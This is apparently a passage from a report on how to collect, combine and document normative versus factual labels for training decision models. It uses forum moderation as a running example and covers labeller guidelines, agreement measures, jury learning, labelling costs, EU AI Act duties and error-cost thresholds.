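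Wang and colleagues report at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems. Some of it is thin, and all seven entries for the life insurance system rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. They conclude that developers should have to show that such a system avoids the flaws before anyone uses it. They called these systems "presumptively illegitimate" in their 2023 draft, while in the abstract of the published 2024 version they write that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms".

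However, simple formulas have a long record of predicting as well as experts or better. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, starts this history with the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked with the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. Burgess scored each man on 21 factors, such as age and having held a job, and gave him a point for each one in his favour. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

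Burgess also compared his formula with two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists expected a man to complete parole successfully, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 86% for the formula. When they expected a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 51% for the formula. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the formula made a prediction for everyone.

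The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about a dozen more such comparisons in 1954, and later reviews found the same pattern. In a 2000 review of 136 comparisons, mechanical rules were clearly better than experts in 46%, about equal in 48% and clearly worse in under 6%. In a 2006 review of 48 comparisons, statistical methods did better in 52% and experts did better in 10%.

Recht argues that this outcome is nearly inevitable given how researchers keep score. Give each person *i* a prediction *pᵢ* and an outcome *yᵢ*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's result is the average of some score *S(pᵢ, yᵢ)* over everybody. People with the same recorded data *x* must get the same prediction *p*. If the event happens to a share *q* of them, that group's average score is

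q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

The best *p* therefore depends only on *q* and the scoring method. If the score is the squared error, (p − y)², the best prediction is *q*. Suppose 30 of 100 people with identical records reoffend. Predicting 0.3 for all of them gives an average error of 0.21, and predicting 0.5 gives 0.25. An expert whose hunches are unrelated to the outcome, and who predicts 1 for a random 30 people and 0 for the rest, will average about 0.42. Nobody knows *q* in advance, but if the future resembles the past, the rate in past cases is a good estimate of it.

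The argument assumes that the expert and the formula have the same data. Meehl's counterexample was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict better than the formula whether he goes this Friday. Meehl proposed counting how often experts are right when they claim to have spotted such an exception, and ignoring them if they do worse than the formula.

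The two sides mostly answer different questions. The actuarial record shows which method predicts better once people have chosen the outcome, the data and the scoring method. Wang and colleagues mainly object to how people make those choices. The health-care algorithm might have predicted costs better than any doctor without answering that objection. Recht also accepts much of the criticism. He warns that formulas go out of date, that relying on them can erode expertise, and that they suit only questions with a short list of possible answers.

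The record does weaken the objection about limited accuracy, because limited accuracy counts against a formula only if the people it replaces would do better. Wang and colleagues mostly compare systems with what their developers promised, and a system can fall well short of those promises and still make fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced.

Researchers still disagree mainly about how often a prediction is enough to make a decision. Some economists and computer scientists, including Jon Kleinberg, argue that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect the weather, so a forecast is enough. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real-world problem of this kind among those they examined. For instance, a higher bail amount can make a defendant more likely to reoffend.

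Recht and all four critics later co-wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which recommends judging a predictive system by what happens to people after an institution adopts it. By that standard the results are mixed. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for identifying likely dropouts suggested it had little or no effect.

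### Copying past decisions

A forum with ten years of moderation records already has a large set of normative labels, made by people who knew the rules and whose decisions had consequences. A model trained on the records can also average out some differences between strict and lenient moderators.

A model trained on people's past decisions will also learn their consistent mistakes. St George's Medical School withdrew an admissions algorithm that screened out women and racial minorities, as it had learned to do from earlier decisions, and a recruiting algorithm at Amazon penalized applicants from women's colleges. Coston notes that both algorithms used past decisions as a proxy for merit. Such a model would look accurate if it were tested against more decisions by the same people.

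A model can also reach the same decisions as people for different reasons. Barocas and colleagues describe essay-grading software that rewards sophisticated vocabulary. Its grades may match teachers' grades most of the time, because good writers tend to use such words, but it doesn't check whether the essay makes sense. A student who learns this can get a high mark by filling a nonsensical essay with sophisticated words.

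Collecting new judgments lets the developer choose the labellers, show them the current rule and record their reasons. It also costs more, and somebody has to decide whose judgment counts. The labellers also need a rule to apply, as a project from 2021 illustrates.

### Moral verdicts without a rule

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model that gave a moral verdict on almost any act a user described. It learned from a large collection of judgments by crowd workers. One source was *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), for which workers read 104,000 short descriptions of situations, many of them titles of Reddit posts or letters to an advice column. They wrote 292,000 rules of thumb in response, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am."

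Workers also labelled the rules. Some labels were evaluative, such as how good or bad an action was, while others were guesses about facts, such as how many people would agree. Forbes and colleagues called the rules "descriptive", meaning that the rules recorded norms people hold rather than prescribing any. The project covered only English-speaking cultures in North America. One situation could produce conflicting rules. For punching a friend who stole from you, one rule was that injuring people is unacceptable and another was that it is OK to want revenge.

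Delphi could take some context into account. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, it called ignoring a phone call from your boss bad, but justifiable if you were in a meeting. Other verdicts were strange. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called spending $15 billion wasteful. Users also easily got it to make racist, sexist and pro-genocide statements.

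Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *A word on machine ethics*, objected to the whole approach. They argued that the labels measured what a particular group of crowd workers thought, so a model trained on them could at best predict a typical answer from that group. Presenting that prediction as a verdict on whether an act is wrong made it a moral judgment for which nobody in particular was accountable. On this view, the 90% agreement in Discover's headline measured how well Delphi predicted opinions, and higher agreement would not have answered the objection.

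The institute added a disclaimer within days and soon required users to accept conditions before asking anything. The first publicity called Delphi a "moral machine", but its makers' final paper has a more modest title, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

A forum's guidelines narrow the labeller's task to deciding whether a comment breaks the forum's rules, rather than whether it is wrong. They also make the forum responsible for the answer, since it chose the rules and can defend them. A language model can now attempt the same task directly from the written guidelines. But guidelines are hard to write in full because people can't always explain how they decide. This is partly why early "expert systems" failed, since developers built them by writing down the reasoning that specialists used. A language model will return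 a verdict even on cases the guidelines don't cover, so nobody may notice that the forum never decided how to handle them.

### Questions to answer before collecting data

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) suggests that builders imagine an oracle who can answer any question about the future, and write down what they would ask. For example, child-welfare hotline staff deciding which reports to investigate might ask whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year.

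The builder should then ask whether knowing the answer would settle the decision. For the hotline, it very nearly would. But a forum that knew exactly who would report the parking comment would still have to decide whether to remove it. For that decision, the builder needs people's judgments or a written rule, and better predictions won't replace them.

If a prediction would help, the next question is how the available record differs from the oracle's answer, and for which people. The hotline's records show whether somebody reported the family again, but people sometimes report families where no harm has occurred and miss others where it has. Coston and colleagues add that poor families and families of colour are more likely to be reported again than other families at the same level of risk.

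The decision may also change the outcome, or determine whether anyone records it. An investigation can lead to services that prevent harm. A model trained on what happened afterwards may then rate similar families as low risk, and the hotline would stop investigating the kind of families it had been helping. A child's later removal from home is a more serious outcome than a second report, but the agency has records of it only for families it investigated at some point.

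The training data may leave out some people altogether. Wang and colleagues note that a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, was trained on records of public services, which don't include better-off families who pay for therapy privately.

Whoever chooses the target also needs the authority to do so. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum argue in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) that specifying an objective involves value judgments. When a public body buys a finished system, the vendor may have already made those judgments. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), Stone and Mittelstadt regard this as a new form of power that needs its own justification, however accurate or fair the system is.

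Finally, the builder should ask what the institution would do without a model. It might use a short list of priority categories, or a formula simple enough to work out by hand. For scarce goods such as college places, Wang and colleagues suggest drawing lots among everyone who meets a minimum standard. People would have to agree on the standard, but they wouldn't have to predict who will do best.

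## Collecting labels that record judgments

A forum that decides to train a model on people's verdicts can easily collect reports of features by accident. In the 2023 experiment, the labels showed fewer violations when people applied a rule than when they only reported features. The labels also depend on who answers, how many people see each item and what the developer does when labelers disagree.

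### Writing the rule

Labellers need a rule they can apply. In *Hate Speech Criteria*, Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) recommend deciding what the labels are for before writing the rule. A social network may want a broad definition of hate speech to keep its users safe, while a system that supports law enforcement should flag only what a court could punish.

They list five points that a definition of hate speech should settle: which groups it covers, whether those include socially dominant groups, whether it matters who is speaking, what kind of negative reference to the group counts, and what harm the remark could do. They would call "They should lock you up!" hate speech only if something in the message, such as a slur, tied the threat to the target's membership of a group. A definition based on Belgian law would also cover groups defined by language, unlike one based on Dutch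 law.

The imaginary forum's guidelines leave many such points open. They ban obscene language but don't define it, so a labeller has to guess whether "damn" counts and whether a comment may quote an insult in order to object to it. The forum can find many of these gaps by asking a few people to apply a draft to the same batch of comments and then discussing every disagreement. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) treats disagreement under a shared set of guidelines as a sign that somebody misapplied them or that they need more work. Guidelines that grow this way can become very long. The guidelines a Facebook whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages.

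No written rule will settle every case. Khurana and colleagues note that even courts struggle to interpret hate speech laws consistently. But a rule can at least give labellers a default, such as letting a comment stay when they are unsure.

### Asking for the verdict

A factual labelling task for the forum, modelled on the one in the 2023 experiment, might read:

> We would like you to identify some attributes of this comment. Does it make negative remarks about a sensitive personal characteristic? Is it threatening? Does it use obscene language?

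To collect normative labels, the forum could ask instead:

> Our forum removes comments that break its guidelines. A comment breaks them if it makes negative remarks about race, religion or another sensitive personal characteristic, threatens a person or group, or uses obscene language. We will use your answers to train a system that removes comments automatically. Does this comment break the guidelines? If so, which ones?

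In the second version, labellers see the rule, learn how their answers will be used, and give a verdict followed by their reasons. Balagopalan and colleagues did most of this in their normative condition, but they did not test how much it matters that labellers know the consequences. They suspect that people find fewer violations because they want to avoid a harmful mistake. If so, knowing the consequences could matter a lot, because labellers would need to know how serious the harm is. Someone might accept removing a borderline comment but not banning its writer, so the forum shouldn't use verdicts about removal to train a system that suspends accounts.

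The forum can use the reasons to check the verdicts. If a labeller marks a comment as obscene but lets it stay, she may have made a mistake or found an exception that the guidelines should include.

A developer could also ask labellers only for their reasons and derive the verdict from those. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) had two people mark which of 12 guidelines applied to each of 200 sentences. These labellers did not know that the researchers would use the marks to class each sentence as subjective or objective. The marks showed how each person had used the guidelines, and a developer who later wanted different classes could derive them from the same marks. Two other labellers, who chose the class directly, reported consulting the guidelines mainly for hard sentences.

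Labellers took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences to mark which guidelines applied, compared with 60 to choose a class. They also agreed less about the guidelines than about the resulting class. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement in the two batches of sentences was 0.29 and 0.39 on the guidelines, and 0.46 and 0.58 on the class.

This method suits factual categories such as subjectivity. On a forum it would bring back the original problem, because someone who marks "obscene language" without knowing that the mark removes the comment is giving a factual label. Ruggeri and colleagues fairly object that labellers asked for both may settle on a verdict and then look for a guideline to fit it. Balagopalan and colleagues reply, in effect, that respected institutions do the same. Justices of the US Supreme Court vote on the outcome before one of them writes the reasons,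 and juries usually return a verdict without first reporting the facts they found.

### How much guidance labellers need

Röttger and colleagues measured how much written guidance can increase agreement among labellers. They randomly divided 60 people in the UK into three groups of 20 and asked everyone to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They chose posts on which three earlier labellers had split two to one, to make disagreement likely.

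| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None; use your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how much a group of labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

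κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if everyone always agrees and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. Chance agreement can be high when one answer is common. If 80% of all labels are the same, two labels picked at random will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The first group's results imply a chance agreement of about 67.4%, so its observed agreement of 73.9% was only slightly better, and kappa is (0.739 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674) = 0.20.

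The second and third groups answered the same question, but only the detailed guidelines produced agreement. People given the short definition seem to have relied on their own opinions. The codes in the 2023 experiment were about as short, so its normative labellers may also have relied heavily on their own ideas of what a school or forum should allow.

High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right or that they are normative. Twenty people who follow the same bad guideline will agree too. The two research teams also use "descriptive" differently. Röttger and colleagues call the first group's task "descriptive" because the answers describe the labellers' own beliefs, and the second group's "prescriptive" because the guidelines prescribe one belief for everyone to apply. Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" for answers that describe the item, so they count both tasks as descriptive.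 Even with detailed criteria, labellers in the second group were deciding whether a post belonged to the category "hate speech". The question did not mention a rule against hate speech or what would happen to the post. In this report's terms, both groups gave factual labels.

Applying criteria can be hard to distinguish from judging a violation. Röttger and colleagues' main example of prescriptive labelling is a company that needs a model to enforce its content policy. A labeller who realizes that the "criteria" are such a policy may treat the question as a request for a verdict. A forum that wants verdicts should therefore tell its labellers that they are applying its rules, and give them detailed guidelines to help them apply the same standard.

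### Who should judge

Guidelines reduce the labellers' influence without removing it. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which instructions written to counter racial bias in hate speech labels reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, argues that the choice of labellers should depend on how much the guidelines leave to their judgment. Outsiders can apply a precise rulebook, but if labellers must decide for themselves what is hateful, people from the targeted group may notice things that others miss. In one cyberbullying study described by Bhandari, outside labellers were less likely than the people who had written the posts to notice implicit references to bullying. Röttger and colleagues recommend recruiting people with varied backgrounds even under strict guidelines, because every set of guidelines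 has gaps. Their advice seems safer for normative labels, since the gaps often concern how bad a remark must be to warrant removal.

The institution's own officers, such as a forum's moderators, know the rules and have the authority to apply them. But they may share habits that the institution would rather not automate. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest collecting new judgments under conditions designed to reduce bias instead of reusing old decisions. For example, the forum could hide writers' names from its moderators and give the moderators more time per comment than usual. Outside experts may know things the officers don't, such as what a coded insult means, but they have no special authority to decide what the forum should tolerate.

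Crowd workers lack moderators' authority and usually their training. Their verdicts show how ordinary readers would apply the rules, which helps a forum that wants its decisions to make sense to users. Balagopalan and colleagues warn that workers on Mechanical Turk may disagree less than a broader group of people would, so a crowd's consensus may partly reflect who signs up. In one workable arrangement, moderators write the guidelines and decide a set of reference cases, a varied crowd labels most of the comments, and people from targeted groups review comments about their own groups.

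### How many people should judge each item

Most of the 11 collections of abusive language that Röttger and colleagues reviewed had five or fewer labels per item, which is enough for clear cases but not for close ones. If 90% of all suitable labellers would say that a comment breaks the rules, a majority of three labellers chosen at random from the whole pool will say so 97% of the time. If only 60% would say so, the majority will find a violation 65% of the time with three labellers, 68% with five, and 83% with 21.

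The forum can save money by starting with three labels per comment and asking more people wherever those three disagree. This misses some close cases, because three people will be unanimous about 28% of the time even when opinion is split 60 to 40. Having more people label a random sample of the unanimous comments would show how often this happens.

Measuring the full range of opinion takes many more people. One study in the review collected labels from 641 people but covered only 15 examples.

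### What to do when labellers disagree

Suppose someone posts "Typical woman driver, blocking the whole street again", and 15 men and 5 women judge whether the comment violates the forum's guidelines. Five of the men and four of the women say it does. The developer could turn these 20 answers into at least three different labels.

| Method | Calculation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 9 of 20 find a violation | No violation |
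| Keep every label | 9 ÷ 20 | 0.45 |
| Jury of six men and six women | (6 × 5/15 + 6 × 4/5) ÷ 12 = 0.57 | Violation |

Majority voting is simple, but it gives a comment that a large minority would remove the same label as one that nobody would remove. It can also overrule the same minority repeatedly. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of a model for detecting toxic comments, whose AUC fell from 0.95 in the usual test to 0.73 when the researchers took account of the people who disagreed with the majority.

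Keeping every label preserves how close the vote was and lets the developer choose a threshold later. Balagopalan and colleagues trained their models on individual answers partly for this reason. But readers can't tell from the figure of 0.45 that most of the women objected and most of the men didn't. The figure also depends on the mix of people who took part. If ten men and ten women had answered in the same proportions, it would have been 0.57.

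In Gordon and colleagues' method, called jury learning, the developer chooses that mix explicitly, for instance a jury of six men and six women. A model learns to predict how each individual labeller in a dataset would rate a new comment. The system draws labellers who fit the jury's makeup, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with other draws and takes the median of the averages. The developer can use different juries for comments about religion and comments about politics, and can look up the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

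Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for judging toxicity. Non-White people had 2.9 times the representation on these juries that they had in the original dataset, and non-binary people had 31.5 times. The juries changed the classification of 14% of comments. The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

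Those results show that the choice of jury affects decisions, but not that the 14% of decisions that changed were better. The votes are also predictions, so a person can be counted as voting to remove a comment she has never read. And the method does not change the question that labellers answered. If they rated comments for toxicity, any jury drawn from them still gives an opinion about toxicity. To get a jury's view under its own guidelines, the forum would need labellers to judge comments by those guidelines.

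A developer could also pick a jury to get the result he wants. Gordon and colleagues defend the method only "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". Their best reply is that every method has a jury, and under majority voting it is whoever signed up for the task, which usually nobody examines.

Before choosing a jury, the forum should find out why people disagreed. The men and women in the example may have read the rule differently. Some may not have counted a joke based on a stereotype as a "negative remark" about gender. The forum can settle that by adding a sentence to the guidelines and collecting the labels again. If people still disagree when the rule is clear, they probably differ about what the forum should tolerate, and someone has to decide how much each view counts.

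### Using language models as labellers

A language model can reread a long policy for every comment and still judge thousands of comments in the time a person needs to judge a few. But Nunes and colleagues found that models' answers vary less than people's, so a forum that relied on a model might never learn that people split 9 to 11 over the comment on women drivers.

A model's answer can also depend on a single word in the question, as it did in tests by Bhargava and colleagues. Collecting verdicts under several reasonable wordings would at least show which comments are affected.

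The forum could send those comments to people, along with a random sample of the rest, because a model can also be consistently wrong. It should set aside some comments labelled only by people for testing. If it trains one model on another's verdicts and tests it on more of those verdicts, a high score shows only that the first model has learned to copy the second.

### What the labels cost

Balagopalan and colleagues paid $5,140.24 for the clothing labels, $5,944.24 for meals, $7,123.98 for pets and $5,616.10 for comments, which comes to $23,824.56 before tax. With 2,000 items per code, 20 labellers per item and three conditions, that bought

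4 × 2,000 × 20 × 3 = 480,000 judgments

at just under five cents each. (If the payments covered only the two main conditions, the price would be about 7.4 cents.) Each judgment covers one person's answers to all the questions about one item. The researchers aimed to pay at least $12 an hour, which at five cents leaves about 15 seconds per item. Normative labels took longer than factual ones, so they paid slightly more for those.

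At that price, a forum could get 20 verdicts on each of 2,000 comments for about $2,000. More careful work costs more because it takes longer. Ruggeri and colleagues' labellers needed about 90 seconds per sentence to mark the relevant guidelines. At $12 an hour, that would cost 30 cents per sentence, compared with 12 cents for choosing a class.

Expert judgments are far more expensive because experts charge more and their cases take longer to read. If a lawyer charges $200 an hour and needs three minutes per case, each judgment costs $10, about 200 times as much as in the 2023 experiment, and 40,000 of them would cost $400,000. A bail file or loan application may take much longer to read. Experts may also need training on the guidelines and time to discuss their disagreements.

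A developer can limit the cost by using experts only for difficult cases. Paying three lawyers to judge the 200 items that most divided a crowd would cost $6,000 at the same rates. This works only if the crowd can recognize a difficult case, which is more plausible for rude comments than for legal files.

### Recording what labellers answered

Developers often reuse data that somebody else labelled, and a column headed "hateful: yes/no" doesn't show whether the labellers were asked for their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues had trouble working this out even for published research. Two of the 11 collections they reviewed didn't clearly fit either of their categories. The researchers had to infer from the prompts that the most "descriptive" collections were meant to record people's own opinions, because the creators hadn't said so explicitly.

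Balagopalan and colleagues want suppliers of data or models to publish the labelling prompts and name the normative uses that the model suits. If a model was trained on factual labels, they think its supplier should at least say so, describe the test data and warn that the model may do worse at judging violations. They recommend recording such details in a datasheet, a standard form that describes how a dataset was made. The forum's datasheet would need the full instructions and the version of the guidelines that labellers saw, including what they were told about removal. It should also describe the labellers and keep each person's answers as well as the combined label, so that later users can combine the answers differently.

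The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will make some of this a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. The high-risk uses listed in *Annex III* include assessing people's creditworthiness, estimating for law enforcement whether someone will reoffend, and helping judges apply the law to the facts of a case, but not moderating online comments.

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers who train high-risk systems to have suitable practices for labelling their data. These practices must also cover their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A lender, for example, would have to consider what it assumes a missed payment shows. If a high-risk system involves no training, the requirements still apply to its test data. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires technical documentation that includes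 the developers' labelling procedures and what they designed the system to optimize.

Neither text explicitly requires developers to record the exact question or to distinguish factual labels from normative ones. A developer might try to meet the labelling requirement by writing that three people labelled each file and the majority decided, but an inspector would learn little from this about what the labels mean. *TechOps* (2025) offers templates for the documentation. A recent amendment simplifies the duties of smaller firms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

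The same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards meant to help developers comply were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one of these standards, on quality management, as published.

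A private lender whose scoring model is in use before December 2027 has to follow the high-risk rules only if the model's design changes significantly after that date. Developers and users of older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

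## Training the model and setting the threshold

A forum that already has factual labels for thousands of comments would probably rather repair a model trained on them than pay for a full set of verdicts. Whether this will work depends on why the two kinds of label differ. A higher threshold may fix the model if people who apply a rule only want to be surer before they find a violation, but the forum will need new labels if they consider things the factual labels don't cover. The difference has at least three plausible explanations, and more than one may be right.

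### The cost of a wrong verdict

Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that people find fewer violations because a wrong verdict can harm somebody. In their experiment, people in the normative condition often gave the benefit of the doubt in close cases.

A short calculation shows how this could change the labels. Suppose a labeller thinks that a comment breaks the rules with probability *p*. Let *c_FP* be the cost of a false positive and *c_FN* the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. If she finds a violation, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If she finds none, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Finding a violation is the better choice when

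p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived a more general version for machine learning that also accounts for any harm from correct decisions. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the labeller should find a violation when *p* is above 0.5. If a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation, she should find one only when *p* is above 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, a ratio that gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 0.91.

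Now suppose that ten labellers read the same comment, and that their estimates of *p* are

0.4, 0.45, 0.55, 0.6, 0.6, 0.65, 0.7, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9.

Eight of them will say yes if each answers yes above 0.5, but only three will if each requires 0.75. The label falls from 80% to 30%, although nobody has changed their mind about the comment, because five people are between 0.5 and 0.75. Clear cases have few people in that range, which fits the finding that contentious items usually showed more differences.

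Research on juries gives this explanation mixed support. Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, asked judges, jurors and students how likely a defendant's guilt would have to be before they would convict. The median juror wanted 9.5 chances out of 10 for murder and 7.5 for petty larceny. Students' answers were 9.3 and 7.9, and judges' were 9.2 and 8.7. All three groups said they needed more certainty when more was at stake, although the law sets the same standard for both crimes.

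Jurors don't clearly require more certainty to convict when the punishment is harsher. Teitcher (2017), in *On Informing Jurors of Potential Sanctions*, had mock jurors rate how likely a defendant was to be guilty and then give a verdict, and used the two answers to estimate the rating at which a juror was equally likely to convict or acquit. In one experiment, 102 people judged either a grand theft or a manslaughter case with otherwise identical facts. They expected a harsher sentence for manslaughter but needed no more certainty to convict. In another, with 297 people, telling jurors to expect a sentence of 7 to 20 years rather than 2 to 6 years made no difference to the certainty they needed. Teitcher also describes a 1978 study that found slightly fewer convictions when the punishment was severe, and nine later studies with more than a thousand adults that failed to replicate it.

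These results weaken the error-cost explanation but don't refute it. All of Teitcher's jurors were deciding whether to convict somebody, whereas the factual labellers in the 2023 experiment had no verdict to give. Going from no consequences to some may matter more than going from a short sentence to a long one. The explanation also doesn't fit well with the gap being about twice as large for meals as for comments, since barring a plate of food accuses nobody. But the meal photos may have included more close calls.

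### The wording of a rule and its purpose

People may also find fewer violations because they think about what the rule is for. If a household bans shoes indoors to keep the floor clean, a guest in new shoes breaks the wording of the rule without defeating its purpose, so people may not judge it a violation.

A rule's wording and its purpose both affect people's verdicts, and how much each matters depends on how much time people have to think. Nunes and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Flanagan and colleagues in which some people had to answer within 4 seconds and others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. In the hurried group, breaking the rule's wording raised the share who found a violation by about 48 percentage points, and defeating its purpose raised it by about 39. In the group that waited, the figures were about 66 and 24. A forum that rushes its labellers may therefore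 get verdicts that depend more on what the labellers think the rule is meant to prevent.

Considering a rule's purpose can make people stricter or more lenient. Someone who thinks a ban on obscene language exists to prevent abuse may allow "damn" in a complaint about parking but remove a cruel comment that contains no obscene word. The 2023 experiment would mostly have captured the lenient effect, because the researchers picked items that arguably had a listed feature, and probably few of those violated a rule's purpose without violating its wording.

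Telling people the setting but not the rule made little difference to how they labelled meals and pets, which is some evidence against this explanation. But they were still reporting features. Someone who is asked whether a meal contains a significant amount of fried food cannot say that it does but that the school should serve it anyway.

A developer might instead hope to get verdicts that take purpose into account from a language model. Nunes and colleagues found that both wording and purpose affected the judgments of the first four models they tested. To check whether this result was fragile, they gave four smaller models (Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3) differently worded instructions and reversed the answer scale. Wording and purpose still affected every model's judgments. The correlation between the models' average judgments and people's was typically about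 0.91, and never below 0.77.

They also told models either to answer within 4 seconds or to reflect for 15 seconds, although neither instruction changed how much computation a model did. The instructions did not affect GPT-4o's or Llama 3.2's answers. Answers from Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the same direction as people's, while those from GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 changed in ways that people's did not. Developers should therefore leave irrelevant remarks about time out of labelling prompts.

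Finally, the researchers varied how much five newer models could reason before answering. On short cases like the one about shoes, this made no detectable difference to the judgments of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini or Gemini 3.5 Flash. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5's judgments depended less on the wording, and GPT-OSS 120B's judgments also changed.

### Verdicts that change how the facts look

People may also adjust their view of the facts to fit the verdict they are leaning towards. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, gave students a fictional lawsuit. An investor had posted a negative message online about a software company, the company had then collapsed, and it was suing him for libel. The case depended on six disputed points, such as whether his message was well founded, whether it caused the collapse and whether the internet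 is more like a newspaper or a telephone system.

Before hearing about the lawsuit, the students had rated the same points as separate questions. On a scale from −5 to 5, where higher numbers favoured Quest, students who would later side with Quest averaged 0.37 and those who would side with the investor averaged −0.20. After their verdicts, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56. Students on both sides had at first liked the newspaper and telephone comparisons about equally, but each side ended up favouring the one that supported its verdict. The 48 students in the main analysis split 26 to 22, but three quarters were highly confident.

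The shift began before the students had formally decided. Holyoak and Simon told one group to wait for another judge's ruling before reaching a verdict, and asked the students for ratings while they waited. These ratings had already moved about as far as the final ones, so the students weren't only justifying a decision after making it.

Simon and Mahan's study suggests that judgments about facts can also influence verdicts. They played a recorded homicide trial to 69 jurors and 88 students. Of the jurors who gave a verdict straight away, 51% said guilty, compared with 38% of those who first estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the act. For students, the figures were 20% and 9%. The groups were small enough that either difference could be due to chance, but in both, guilty verdicts were less common among those who estimated the probability first.

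Balagopalan and colleagues doubt that this kind of influence explains their results. Holyoak and Simon's students weighed conflicting arguments and changed their earlier ratings, whereas the labellers applied a short rule to one item. Different people also answered under each set of instructions.

The earlier check on the order of questions supports them, but it doesn't rule out that a labeller's leaning affects the features she reports. A labeller who is inclined to let a dog stay may see it as less aggressive, whichever question she answers first. That would help explain why the normative group reported 11 of the 12 features less often. But the students' ratings moved towards whichever side each student favoured, so the same process should make a labeller who leans towards a violation see more features. Something else, such as the harm of a wrongful accusation, would have to explain why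 people leaned towards leniency in the first place.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time while keeping the rule's wording fixed.

| Explanation | What to change | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of errors | The consequence of a yes, from a second review to a ban | Worse consequences for the writer mean fewer violations, while people's estimates of *p* stay the same |
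| Purpose | The stated reason for the rule | Some comments gain violations and others lose them |
| Verdicts influence facts | Whether the same people rate features before or after learning the rule | Ratings move towards each person's own verdict, in both directions |

The error-cost explanation also implies that researchers could reverse the gap. If they told labellers that someone could get hurt when a threat stays up, missing a violation would become the worse mistake, and the labellers should find more violations than the factual labels imply.

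Asking people for both verdicts and estimates of *p* would be especially useful, because Teitcher's method could then show whether they had changed their estimates or the certainty they required. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports that changing the standard of proof in a complex legal case changed people's decisions, but their views of the evidence still shifted towards those decisions in the same pattern as before. This suggests that people can respond to a demand for more certainty and still adjust their view of the facts to fit their verdicts.

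### When a higher threshold is enough

Suppose that for every comment, the share of people who say it violates the forum's guidelines is 15 percentage points lower than the share implied by the factual labels. The forum wants to remove comments that most people would say violate the guidelines. Its model, trained on factual labels, scores four comments as follows.

| Model's score | Share who would find a violation | Removed at 0.5? | Removed at 0.65? |
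|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 40% | Yes | No |
| 0.60 | 45% | Yes | No |
| 0.70 | 55% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.85 | 70% | Yes | Yes |

A threshold of 0.5 wrongly removes the first two comments, and raising it to 0.65 corrects both mistakes without retraining the model. Changing the threshold can still work if the shift isn't exactly 15 points everywhere, as long as a comment with a higher score never has a lower share of people who would remove it.

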